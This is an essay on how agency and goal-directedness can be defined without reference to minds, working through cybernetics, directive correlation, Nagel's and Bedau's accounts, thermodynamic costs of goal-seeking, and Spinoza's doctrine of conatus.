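# Agency without mind: self-maintaining systems and the definition of an agent

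## The question and the test cases

An agent is a system that does things, as opposed to one in which things merely happen. Most philosophical work on agency has started from the familiar example of people and their beliefs, desires and intentions. Biologists and roboticists want to apply the word more widely, to cells, insects and machines, where attributing beliefs is questionable or clearly inappropriate. Some of them, and some philosophers, have therefore looked for a definition that refers only to a system's organisation and behaviour. The proposals range from Spinoza's metaphysics to the thermodynamics of storms, and they differ on whether even something as ordinary as a candle flame is an agent.

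When a bacterium swims toward a higher concentration of sugar, people readily say that it is going to get food. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman remarks that they say this "without attributing consciousness", in a summary of his book *Investigations* published under the same title by Ake and Davies (2002). Yet the bacterium is a physical system like any other, and Kauffman (2002) points out in *What must a physical system be to be able to act on its own behalf?* that physics describes only happenings, not doings. A chemist could explain the bacterium's movement entirely in such terms: receptors bind sugar, proteins change shape, and the motors that turn the cell's whip-like flagella run a little longer in one direction. The problem is where getting food fits into that account. Kauffman proposes, with open doubt, that a system acts on its own behalf when it can reproduce and can carry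 out a thermodynamic work cycle.

An eliminativist about agency rejects the question, holding that there are only physical interactions and that "getting food" is shorthand for a description too long to write out. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, replies that the eliminativist still has to explain why the shorthand works for some systems and not for others. That seems right, because even a useful fiction has conditions of use, and those conditions would be most of what we want from a definition of agency.

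Agency can also have a very broad sense, in which anything that changes another thing acts on it, as acid acts on limestone. In this sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, agency is virtually everywhere. This sense doesn't distinguish a bacterium that swims from one that the current sweeps along, which is the distinction that prompted the question.

### The standard account of action

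The usual philosophical account of action goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). Suppose someone turns on the light and alerts a burglar she knows nothing about. She turned on the light intentionally and alerted the burglar unintentionally, but she did both, because they were a single event that was intentional under one of its descriptions. An event that is intentional under no description is not an action. The everyday verb "do" is a poor guide to what counts as an action because, as an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it also covers coughing, sneezing and blinking.

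On this account, acting intentionally means acting for a reason. Davidson held that a reason consists of a desire and a belief. A woman who flips a switch, for example, wants the room lit and believes that the switch will light it. He added that the reason has to cause the movement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he argued that people have many reasons for what they do but act on only one of them. The woman might also have wanted to test the new bulb. If that desire played no part in her action, it is because her desire for light caused the movement.

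A movement is not an action just because mental states cause it. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to rid himself of the man hanging on his rope by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His mental states have caused the movement he wanted to make, but he has not acted. Mental states must therefore cause a movement in the right way for it to be an action, and philosophers still disagree about what the right way is. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) conceded that his paper on agency had left the central request for an analysis unanswered.

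With bacteria, it is already hard to justify attributing beliefs or desires to them. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, explains why Davidson restricted agency to human beings. Davidson held that an agent needs attitudes toward propositions, that these attitudes require the concepts of truth and falsity, and that those concepts require language. On that view dogs do not act either. Other philosophers require less, and credit an animal with beliefs and desires whenever that best explains its behaviour. But a plain drive, with no representation of a goal, may explain the behaviour as well as a desire would, and a single cell does very little that a belief is needed to explain.

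The dispute about machines is different. Daniel Dennett holds that we are right to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour, and on that view nothing obvious rules out artificial agents. Most defenders of the standard account are realists who require internal states with the right content. Whether any machine has such states depends on what mental representation is, and there is no agreed theory of that.

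A defender can answer that the account was meant only for intentional agency, and that simpler kinds may also exist. This is reasonable, but it leaves the simpler kinds undefined. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of them.

### Too wide and too narrow

A definition of agency can be too broad. If an agent is whatever keeps its form against disturbance, a boulder and the solar system both qualify, and "agent" means no more than "stable". In a 2024 review of three essays on agency in nature, Lenny Moss describes a school of thought that accepts agency in all matter and says that this view largely leaves out questions about norms. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook has a milder version of the same problem. It defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving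 its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which covers a great many things if interpreted generously.

A definition can also exclude clear cases of agency, as Davidson's excludes dogs. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give a less obvious example in *Defining Agency* (2009). If an action is a movement that the system powers with its own energy, a bacterium acts when it swims but not when it drifts. This definition would exclude the flight of a gliding bird, which is plainly going somewhere but lets the wind carry it and spends only enough energy to make small corrections of its wings. Barandiaran and his colleagues also complain that many definitions are incomplete. Pattie Maes's 1994 definition of an agent as a system that "tries" to fulfil a set of "goals", for example, leaves both terms unexplained.

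Testing definitions against clear cases risks deciding the question in advance. Moss reports that Samir Okasha, who compared four notions of an agent for use in biology, found the intentional one too demanding and the minimal one not demanding enough. Okasha leaned toward a notion based on flexible, goal-oriented response, though it fails to separate organisms from other flexible systems. Moss asks whether it should separate them. Someone who decides beforehand that agency sets organisms apart will reject any definition that also covers other systems, without learning whether the storm or the machine is an agent.

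### Terms from physics

Definitions of an agent that don't refer to beliefs and desires rely on physics, mostly the physics of heat. A cup of tea left on a table cools to room temperature and then stops changing. It is then in equilibrium, meaning that no temperature difference remains to drive a flow of heat.

On the way there it produces entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many arrangements of the molecules are compatible with a body's overall state. When heat Q leaves tea at temperature T₁ for a room at the lower temperature T₂, the tea loses entropy Q/T₁ and the room gains a larger amount, Q/T₂. The difference, Q/T₂ − Q/T₁, is the entropy production. For 1,000 joules passing from tea at 350 kelvin (77 °C) to a room at 293 kelvin (20 °C), it is about 0.56 joules per kelvin. By the second law of thermodynamics, entropy production is never negative, and it is zero at equilibrium.

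Free energy is the part of a system's energy that is available to do work. A charged battery can run a fan, but the air in a room can't while everything there is at the same temperature, even though the air holds plenty of energy. At a constant temperature T, free energy is F = U − TS, where U is the system's internal energy and S is its entropy. The most work the system can do is equal to the drop in F.

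Work is energy used to do something, such as lift a weight or turn the fan. Kauffman borrows a definition of it as the constrained release of energy. Steam from an open pan spreads in every direction and moves almost nothing, but steam inside a cylinder can only push the piston. The cylinder is a constraint, a structure that channels a process and outlasts it, at least over the period being considered. Barandiaran's example is a flour sieve. To explain which grains fall through, we need to know the size of the holes and hardly anything about each grain's path. In Ake and Davies, the physicist Paul Davies makes a similar point about a chess computer, whose circuits constrain physical processes so that the pieces on the screen follow the rules of chess, even though the laws of physics do not contain those rules.

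The whirlpool over a bath drain is a dissipative structure, an ordered pattern that depends on a continuing flow of energy or matter. It lasts only while water runs through it, whereas a stone keeps its shape without any supply. Physicists study such patterns in a thin layer of liquid over a heat source. With gentle heating, heat moves upward by conduction. Beyond a certain threshold of heating, the liquid forms regular rolling cells, which carry heat faster than conduction did and vanish when the heating stops. Nobody shapes the cells from outside, and the pattern as a whole helps to keep its molecules moving together.

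The last term, "attractor", means a state or cycle of states that a system ends up in from many different starting points. For example, a clock's pendulum settles into the same steady swing whether it starts with a light push or a harder one.

### Norms that nobody sets

A norm is a standard by which a system's states or actions count as good or bad. Physical law alone supplies no norms, and the fact that a system ends up in some state doesn't imply that it ought to be there. Barandiaran and colleagues remark that planets cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. A clock that loses ten minutes a day does fail, but by a standard that comes from its makers and owners.

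A norm is natural if no designer or observer sets it. The usual candidates come from living things. A houseplant without water wilts, and this seems bad for the plant whether or not anyone owns it or looks at it. Barandiaran and colleagues explain this impression by describing how a cell stays in existence. Its parts break down, and it continues only because its own reactions keep repairing and replacing them. The reactions must do this for the cell to go on existing, and they can fail, so the standard they have to meet comes from the cell's organisation rather than from an observer.

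Does this "have to" mean any more than it does in "a fire has to have air"? Kant thought that people cannot avoid judging organisms to be purposive, but he took this as a fact about human judgement. He thought science could use such judgements as a guide but could not explain them. Moss considers the work of reconciling natural norms with a scientific picture of the world unfinished.

### Nine cases

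Any definition of agency ought to yield a verdict, and a reason for it, on each of these systems.

- A marble in a bowl. Released at the rim, it rolls down, rocks to and fro and comes to rest at the bottom. After a nudge it returns.
- A thermostat. It switches a heater on when the room falls below a temperature that someone has chosen, and off when the room rises above it.
- A candle flame. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws up the liquid, and the wax vaporises and burns, which supplies the heat.
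- A hurricane. Moist air rises from a warm sea, its vapour condenses and gives off heat, and the heated air rises further and draws in more moist air below. Over land the storm weakens.
- A stick against a rock in a stream. The current bends round the stick and forms an eddy, and the eddy pins the stick to the rock. Philosophers use the case to ask whether anything that helps to keep itself in place thereby has a goal.
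- A self-moving oil droplet. It sits in water and carries a chemical that reacts at its surface. The reaction makes the surface tension uneven, which sets the liquid flowing and drives the droplet along until the chemical runs out.
- A bacterium. It swims in straight runs broken by random turns. While the sugar around it increases it turns less often, so that on balance it travels toward the sugar, which it takes in and lives on.
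- A mule. The offspring of a horse and a donkey, it feeds, rests and shies from danger as its parents do, but it is almost always sterile.
- A computer program, such as one that plays chess. It selects moves by a procedure that people wrote or trained, on hardware that people built and supply with electricity.

### Three questions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reduce the many definitions of agency to a rough description: a system doing something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. Each part of this description yields a question. They treat the three parts as conditions that every agent must meet, which is already a theory that others may reject, but the questions can be asked without accepting it.

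One question is what counts as an individual. Gas in a bottle has no boundary of its own, because the bottle supplies it. The pen, lamp and computer on a desk make up a workplace only for the person who works there. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings. They argue that if a boundary exists only because an observer draws it, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs another observer, and so on. In their example of a cat warming her kitten, the cat does the warming, although the kitten benefits. Fred Cummins, whose objection Tomczyk reports, replies that one may just as well treat the feline family as a single system, which then contains the source of the movement.

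Is it the source of the activity? A cell that swells because water seeps through its membrane undergoes something, while a cell that pumps ions out does something. Other cases are harder. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in nearly the same way once they are in the air, and gravity dominates both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues place the difference before the drop. They describe the state S of the system and the state E of its environment by two coupled equations,

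dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)  and  dE/dt = G_Q(S, E),

where Q stands for the conditions under which the two interact. So far the two sides are on a par. A third equation, Δp = H_T(S), breaks the symmetry: over some stretch of time T the system changes p, a part of those conditions, in a way that depends on its own state. The diver's leg muscles exchange solid ground for free fall. A muscle spasm that threw someone off the edge would fit the equation just as well, though, and for that reason a further question remains.

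One question is whether the system can fail by a standard of its own. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease arise inside that person and use that person's energy. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that they are still not actions, because they are not subject to any norm that the person's organisation generates. Tomczyk sees a practical difficulty, since it can be very hard to distinguish a movement that serves the system but misses its goal from one that never had a goal. Anyone who says that a system has failed must therefore show where the standard comes from.

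## Goal-directedness as a pattern of behaviour

A system is goal-directed if it tends toward a certain state or outcome and may succeed or fail in reaching it. In the mid-twentieth century, several engineers, biologists and philosophers tried to define this property by what a system does, without mentioning thoughts or wishes. Such a definition would let us apply the same test to a marble, a thermostat and a bacterium.

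### Correction by error

The attempt grew out of wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the present state and a target. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth turned the idea into a short essay that became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

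Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, define behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, regardless of what is inside the object. This definition is broad. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that a perfectly still object would "behave" if the things around it moved. The three call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy, which rules out a thrown stone and also a soaring bird. Barandiaran and colleagues use a similar example, a glider, against definitions based on energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else.

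They admit that "can interpret" is vague, and use examples to clarify it. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its movement doesn't tend toward any particular final condition. A gun can hit a target, but it works just as well when someone fires it at random. A torpedo that steers by signals from a ship is different, because reaching the ship is part of how it operates.

What the torpedo has is negative feedback. Positive feedback adds some of a machine's output to its input and so amplifies whatever is already happening. With negative feedback, the machine's distance from the goal controls its output, and the output reduces that distance. In the simplest case, if x is the present state and g the goal,

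dx/dt = k(g − x),

where k is a positive number that measures how strongly the machine corrects itself. The larger the error, the faster the correction, and the error shrinks toward zero. The goal doesn't need to act backward in time, since all the steering is done by signals that have already arrived. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that purpose had fallen into disrepute mainly because people took it to involve a cause that comes after its effect.

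They also used feedback to explain a kind of failure. If a machine overshoots badly each time it corrects its course, each correction is larger than the last, and the machine swings more and more widely until it misses its target. Something similar happens when patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, lift a glass of water. Their hand is steady at rest but swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

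Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet their classification includes purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake striking at a frog too quickly to correct its aim on the way. They probably meant that the snake needs a signal from the frog at some point, though not during the strike. A worse problem is that the equation above also describes a cup of tea cooling to room temperature. The tea cools faster the hotter it is, but nobody thinks reaching room temperature is its goal.

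### Matching the response to the circumstances

The theorist Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), looked for what goal-directed systems achieve, whatever mechanism they use. His answer was that their responses fit the circumstances, and would also have fitted other circumstances had those come about. He called this directive correlation. Let R be the response, E the circumstance it has to deal with, and c an earlier cause on which both depend. Write the goal as a condition F(R, E) = 0. The response is directively correlated with the circumstance if

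F(R(c), E(c)) = 0 for every c within some range,

while the condition fails when R and E are mismatched, that is, when the response to one value of c meets the circumstance that another value produces.

Take a house that loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. To stay at 20 °C it needs a heater output of R = 100(20 − E) watts, where E is the outdoor temperature, so the goal condition is

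F(R, E) = R − 100(20 − E) = 0.

Let c be the strength of a cold front that arrives in the afternoon. The front determines how cold the evening will be, and it also chills the house, which makes the thermostat run the heater for longer. The house needs 1,000 watts of heat when it is 10 °C outside and 2,000 watts when it is 0 °C. A 3,000-watt heater supplies these amounts on average by running for one third and two thirds of the time, respectively.

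If we mismatch the pairs, the condition fails. With 1,000 watts on the freezing evening, the house settles at 10 °C, and with 2,000 watts on the milder one, it settles at 30 °C. A heater jammed at 1,000 watts keeps the house at 20 °C only when it is 10 °C outside, so the match is a coincidence and not directive correlation. The 3,000-watt heater can keep the house at 20 °C when the outdoor temperature is between −10 °C and 20 °C, but not beyond that range.

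This definition also covers the snake. The direction of the strike and the position of the frog both depend on where the frog was a moment earlier, so the two can match without any correction during the strike. But the definition now depends on counterfactuals. Tugby (2024) notes in *The property of goal-directedness* that Sommerhoff's terms concern what the system would have done if circumstances had been different.

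### Nagel and the marble in the bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the approach its best-known form in 1961 and defended it again in 1977. He named two signs of goal-directedness. A system is plastic if it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. His favourite example was the water content of mammals' blood, which is about 90 per cent. When the proportion rises or falls, the kidneys change how much water they remove and the muscles change how much they release, until the proportion returns to normal.

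The marble in its bowl also shows these two signs of goal-directedness. Nagel saw that if such cases counted, nearly every process would be goal-directed and the term would be superfluous. He therefore added a requirement from Sommerhoff that Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls somewhat obscure. The variables that govern the system must be independent in principle, so that, within limits, any value of one can occur with any value of the others at the same moment.

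The idea is easiest to see in James Watt's governor for steam engines. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. If we disconnect the governor, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so only the way the parts are put together links the two. By contrast, at a given point on the side of the bowl, gravity and the slope allow exactly one restoring force on the marble, and we can't disconnect anything to allow another.

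In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau reads this requirement in six ways and uses pendulums as counterexamples. If it means only that there must be two independent variables, it excludes an ideal pendulum but not one that hangs from a rubber band, whose length varies with the temperature. If it means that there must be two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet satisfies it. Adding that the restoring forces must be coordinated excludes the magnet case, but also Nagel's own example, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other. Requiring only that the restoring forces be independent of the disturbing ones also fails, since goal-directed systems are the ones that keep the two in balance.

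Nagel's amended version requires independence except for the balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that the marble now meets this condition, because smashing the bowl destroys the balance just as dismantling the governor does. The last amendment he considers requires the causal link between disturbance and correction to be indirect. He responds with a pendulum whose rubber band changes length depending on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, which has an indirect link but is still not goal-directed.

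The smashed bowl seems to me the weakest of these examples, if the independence requirement is read with Sommerhoff's mismatched pairs in mind.

A disconnected governor still has arms that can stand at the wrong spread for the engine's speed, whereas a smashed bowl leaves nothing that could respond wrongly. If we require a part that can respond wrongly, we exclude the marble and the plain pendulum and keep the governor and the heater. But we also include two water tanks joined by a pipe. If we pour water into one tank, some runs across until the levels are equal, and if we close the pipe, each tank can hold any level regardless of the other. Hardly anyone would say the tanks have a goal, so independence can exclude the marble and still fail as a definition.

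Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because nothing benefits from its movement. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble-like body in a bowl-like socket. The marble moves exactly as before, but its movement is now good for something, and we readily say what it is for. Putting the same arrangement inside a large, lifeless planetary system has no such effect, which suggests that the difference comes from the benefit rather than the added complexity. He denies that water is good for the vortex over a bath drain, even though the vortex needs it, because a vortex has no interests. He doesn't explain why a plant has interests and a vortex has none, and says that this would take a theory of value. An account of goals based on benefit would therefore need such a theory, a large commitment that the behavioural approach was supposed to avoid.

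### Fields and attractors

Recent accounts keep plasticity and persistence but explain them differently. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) trace goal-directed behaviour to a larger spatial field that directs the entity from outside. For example, a sugar gradient extends well beyond the bacterium within it, so wherever the bacterium strays, it still meets a local difference in concentration that can guide it back. The bacterium can therefore start from many places and recover from many disturbances.

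The field can't fully explain the behaviour, though. A dead bacterium in the same gradient only drifts, so what the living one does must also depend on its receptors and motors. Gravity and the bowl also surround the marble much as the gradient surrounds the cell, so it is hard to see why the marble shouldn't have a goal too. Babcock and McShea can perhaps accept this, because they treat agency as a further question. On their view, a system's degree of agency depends on how many fields it contains and how deeply they are nested, so a solid glass marble would have very little.

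Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, identifies a goal with an attractor that lies far from equilibrium. Plasticity and persistence follow mathematically, because every attractor has a basin, the set of starting states that lead to it, and the system returns to the attractor after any disturbance that leaves it within the basin. The condition "far from equilibrium" excludes a marble at the bottom of a bowl and a cold cup of tea, since both can stay as they are without a supply of energy. A house kept at 20 °C in winter qualifies because it cools without power.

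A clock also has a goal on Heylighen's definition. Its pendulum keeps swinging only while a spring or a falling weight drives it, and the steady swing counts as the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues, however, used the clock as their example of a machine without a goal. The whirlpool and the rolling cells in a heated liquid also appear to meet the definition. Someone who wants a general theory of how purpose arises from physics may welcome these cases, but the definition is too wide to pick out agents unless something is added to it.

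### Why reaching a goal has a physical cost

Plasticity has a thermodynamic consequence. If a system reaches the same end state from many starting states, its end state doesn't show which one it started from. Yet the basic laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of everything at the end would let us work out the beginning. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, concludes that the missing information must have moved outside the system.

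In an idealised case where N equally likely starting states all lead to a single end state, the system's entropy falls by k ln N, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. By the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. If it rises through the release of heat at temperature T, the heat must be at least kT ln N. For 1,024 starting states at 300 kelvin, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. This is a tiny amount, but the system must release at least that much each time it goes from one of the starting states to the end state.

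Samengo illustrates this with a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. A gas fills two chambers joined by a small door, and a tiny "demon" opens the door only for molecules that approach from the right. Eventually all the gas is on the left, wherever the molecules started. Someone who saw only the gas might say that it tends to shrink. The demon's memory now holds a record of where the molecules came from, and wiping that memory for another round takes energy. If we count the demon as part of the system, the entropy hasn't fallen.

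To succeed repeatedly, a goal-seeker must therefore take in order and get rid of disorder. Animals take in glucose and oxygen and give off carbon dioxide, water and heat. Samengo calls this metabolism in a broad sense and says that non-living goal-seekers need it too. The heated house does something similar. When the outside air is at 10 °C (283 kelvin), the house takes in 1,000 joules of electrical energy per second and releases them into that air as heat, which raises the air's entropy by about 3.5 joules per kelvin every second.

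This is a good argument that a system must lose entropy to have a goal. Samengo's converse claim, that any system whose entropy falls can be given a goal, is much less convincing. The marble would qualify, since friction turns the energy of its fall into heat and removes the trace of where it started. So would the tea, which loses entropy as it cools. Samengo largely accepts this, and leaves observers to draw the boundaries and decide when talk of a goal gives them a simple way to predict what will happen.

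### Missed goals, rival goals and chosen variables

A salmon may swim toward the stream where it hatched even after the stream has dried up. Okasha uses this case to argue against defining goal-directedness in terms of feedback, because there is no stream left to send signals and no final state to reach. Similarly, if we identify goals by the outcomes a system regularly reaches, a machine that always overshoots its goal doesn't seem to have one.

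The usual reply appeals to what would have happened. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. On this view, the cat is after a mouse because it would have chased one if one had appeared. But as Scheffler saw, it would also have gone for a bowl of cream, and it isn't crouching there for cream. Tugby adds the opposite difficulty. Suppose the cat's owner would have offered it salmon just as a mouse came out. Then the cat would not have caught the mouse, even though it was waiting for one.

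The definition can't easily be repaired by adding "unless something gets in the way". Nobody can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, it becomes trivially true that the cat would catch the mouse unless something got in the way. Tugby compares this with defining a live wire as one that would pass a current if a conductor touched it, which fails for a live wire fitted with a device that cuts the power at the moment of contact. He doesn't claim that no definition could work, but he suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property that explains what a system would do, rather than one that consists in what it would do. This accounts for the cat, but it gives up the reduction to behaviour that made the approach attractive.

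Okasha would rather look for an internal state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. Such a state can exist even when the goal doesn't, so the salmon is no longer puzzling. He doesn't require the representation to be conscious, but he isn't sure this account covers every accepted case of goal-directedness, such as a tadpole's growth into a frog. Tugby doubts that simple goal-directed systems literally represent anything.

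Heylighen's attractors raise the problem of rival goals in another form. A system may have several attractors, and a large enough disturbance can move it from one basin to another. If its goal is the attractor of whichever basin it is in, the system cannot fail, because any disturbance that moves it to another basin also changes its goal. Bedau makes a related point about faulty mechanisms. If a thermostat is set to 20 °C but its sensor reads five degrees too high, it will hold the room at 15 °C, and do so plastically and persistently. Judged by behaviour alone, its goal is 15 °C and it is achieving that goal.

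Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to explain error as a lack of coordination among a system's own goals and patterns of movement. They apply this to a well-known mistake that infants make. A baby who has found a toy in one place several times keeps reaching there after watching someone hide it elsewhere. The reach arrives smoothly where it was aimed, but it is a mistake because it doesn't fit with the rest of what the baby is doing. This approach is promising for creatures that do many things at once, but the thermostat has only one loop, so a bad reading can't conflict with anything else in it.

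It is also unclear who chooses the variable. The philosopher Larry Wright discussed plankton that move up and down in the water over the day. He said their goal is to keep the light constant, though the benefit is a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators. Experiments that vary the light separately, using artificial lamps, can show which variable the plankton respond to, but not that they ought to keep it constant.

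Perhaps, then, the goal depends on our interest in the outcome. Bedau objects that nothing would then have had goals before there were people, and that caring where a marble ends up doesn't give the marble a goal. Okasha takes the possibility more seriously. The mechanisms behind a tadpole's development, a salmon's journey and the control of body temperature are quite different, and these processes may share only that their results strike us as if someone had intended them.

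Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that a goal has to belong to an agent, and that cybernetics went wrong by modelling organisms on artefacts such as thermostats, whose purposes come from their makers and users. Tugby recalls a partial answer from Rosenblueth and Wiener, who argued that a weapon might be organised so that it pursues innocent people, whatever its designer intended. The designer's intention therefore doesn't determine which outcome a machine tends toward. But the behavioural accounts don't explain what makes an outcome count as a failure, and the designer's intention may still determine that.

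A thermostat's behaviour is goal-directed in that it brings a room back to the same temperature whether the room is too warm or too cold, in mild weather and in cold. But the thermostat does not maintain itself, because its activity does not contribute to the conditions its existence depends on. People supply its electricity and replace its worn contacts, and it would hold a temperature that slowly warped its own casing just as steadily as any other. A system can therefore be goal-directed in the behavioural sense without being self-maintaining.

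## Spinoza's conatus, literal and metaphorical

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) argued in Part III of his *Ethics* that every individual thing strives to keep itself in existence. He called this striving *conatus*, from a Latin verb meaning "to try". If he was right, a bacterium, a flame, a stone and a thermostat all have something like a goal, without needing conscious thought. Modern writers have applied the word to storms, cells and networks, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

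### The argument of the *Ethics*

Spinoza thought that the laws of nature are the same everywhere, and that we should therefore understand a human being in the same way as anything else. So his general account of what things are also had to explain desire.

The argument starts from Proposition 4, that only an external cause can destroy a thing. Spinoza considered this self-evident, but he also argued that a thing's definition affirms what the thing is and doesn't deny it. So as long as we consider only the thing itself, we find nothing in it that could destroy it.

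Proposition 5 adds that if one thing can destroy another, the two cannot be in the same subject. Otherwise the subject would contain something that could destroy it, which Proposition 4 rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001) interprets this to mean that something that appears to destroy itself must really be at least two things.

Spinoza concludes in Proposition 6 that each thing strives, as far as it can by its own power, to persevere in its being. In Proposition 7, he identifies this striving with the thing's actual essence, so it is what the thing is while it exists rather than one of its activities. He argues in Proposition 8 that the striving has no fixed duration, because a thing with a built-in time limit would end by its own nature, contrary to Proposition 4.

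Propositions 4 and 5 don't establish Proposition 6 by themselves, because a thing that doesn't strive to destroy itself might strive for nothing at all, or for something other than its own preservation. Spinoza also relies on a premise from Part I. There is only one substance, which he called God or Nature, and particular things are modes of it, or ways in which it exists, that each express some of its power. Viljanen (2025), in *Striving*, reports that commentators long tried to derive the conclusion from Propositions 4 and 5 alone, and that recent ones put more weight on this premise about power. Lin, in *Spinoza's Metaphysics of Desire*, for example, argues that the doctrine follows naturally once we understand what it means for finite things to express divine power.

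The premise rules out a thing that does nothing, but it less clearly rules out a thing that uses its power for something other than persevering, such as an annual plant that puts its reserves into seed and dies. The argument comes closer to being valid if "persevere" means only that a thing stays in its present state unless something changes it. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that reading doesn't fit what Spinoza says about people, who try to change their state in order to know more and live more vigorously.

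### How a thing persists

To persevere, a thing must remain the same individual. Spinoza explains how it can in a short treatment of physics after Proposition 13 of Part II. A composite individual consists of bodies that pass their motions to one another in a fixed relation, and it lasts as long as that relation does. According to *Sistemas auto-organizados e conatus* (Rocha and Silva, 2024), the philosopher Hans Jonas matched four consequences of this account to features of living things. The individual survives when new parts of the same nature replace old ones (metabolism), when its parts grow or shrink in proportion (growth), when some of them change direction (the movement of limbs) and when the whole moves from place to place (locomotion).

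In Spinoza's physics, an individual remains the same when its parts are replaced, as long as the relation between them continues. A candle flame fits this description well, because its gas constantly changes while the relation between melting, evaporation and burning continues. A clock whose owner replaces its gears one at a time also fits, because the individual doesn't have to replace its own parts. The description therefore doesn't distinguish the flame, which maintains itself, from the clock, which someone else must maintain.

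### Things that seem to destroy themselves

A burning candle uses up the wax it needs to burn, and a time bomb blows itself apart. Proposition 4 seems to require that these are not genuine individuals. One could accept this, but it is a large concession to make for a premise that was supposed to be self-evident.

Don Garrett, one of the proposition's defenders, argues that a cause inside a thing is still external in Spinoza's sense if it doesn't follow from the thing's essence. A candle's burning has an external cause in this sense, because being alight is no part of what a candle is, and the wax and wick would have lasted for years if nobody had lit them. Spinoza treats suicide the same way. He mentions Seneca, who opened his veins on a tyrant's orders, and says that in other cases hidden external causes have altered a person so much that his body takes on a different nature.

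This works for the candle, especially if we count the flame and the candle as separate individuals. The flame goes out because it runs out of fuel, which was never part of it. The time bomb is a harder case, because its parts are arranged to make it explode. Some natural things are hard cases too. A hurricane that stays in one place reduces its own heat supply by stirring up cold water from below, and an unstable atomic nucleus decays without anything outside triggering it.

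A defender of Proposition 4 could say each time that the destructive factor lies outside the thing's essence, but would need a way to identify that essence before knowing how the thing ends. If the essence excludes, by definition, whatever would destroy the thing, Proposition 4 is true of everything and gives no information about how anything behaves. Tugby found the same problem in the claim that the waiting cat will catch the mouse "unless something gets in the way".

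The argument from definitions also has a problem. The definition of an existing thing has to be consistent, because a definition that contradicted itself would describe nothing. But it doesn't follow that the thing can't later destroy itself. A consistent description of a time bomb, for example, can include when it will explode.

### Between inertia and purpose

Spinoza took much of his wording from physics. René Descartes's first law of nature says that each thing, in so far as it is in itself, always continues in the same state, and Spinoza uses almost the same phrase in Proposition 6. Neither Spinoza's earlier definition of striving nor Thomas Hobbes's includes a purpose. In an earlier book on Descartes, Spinoza defined a body as striving for motion when it is placed so that it would move if nothing prevented it, and he said that this involved no thought. Hobbes used "endeavour", or *conatus*,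 for the small beginnings of motion, and explained appetite and aversion as endeavours in living bodies.

The conatus doctrine of the *Ethics* seems to require more than inertia. Özel and Psarros (2021), in *Conatus, the Will to Persist*, describe inertia as a lifeless body's passive adherence to whatever motion it already has. Spinoza came close to this view in 1670, when he wrote that each thing strives to persevere in its *state*. In the *Ethics* he replaced "state" with "being", a change that Viljanen considers important. Proposition 12 says that the mind strives to imagine whatever increases the body's power of acting. Near the end of the book, Spinoza says that we strive above all to change an infant's body into one capable of many more things (discussed in Critical Legal Thinking's *The nature and significance of the conatus*), which could not happen if the infant persevered in its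 present state.

Yet Spinoza also attacked final causes, the purposes for which things supposedly happen. In the Appendix to Part I, he argues that people notice how useful nature is to them and wrongly conclude that the gods arranged it for their benefit. He says God produces things without choice or design. Commentators disagree about whether this argument rules out purpose in conatus.

Jonathan Bennett and John Carriero think that Spinoza's conatus isn't directed at an end. Their view is supported by the fact that Spinoza took his terms from a physics without purposes. He also says that we judge something good because we strive for it, rather than the other way round, so an end has no independent role in explaining what we do. Viljanen takes a similar position, comparing a thing's effects to the properties of a geometrical figure. A triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees because of what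 a triangle is, and not for the sake of anything.

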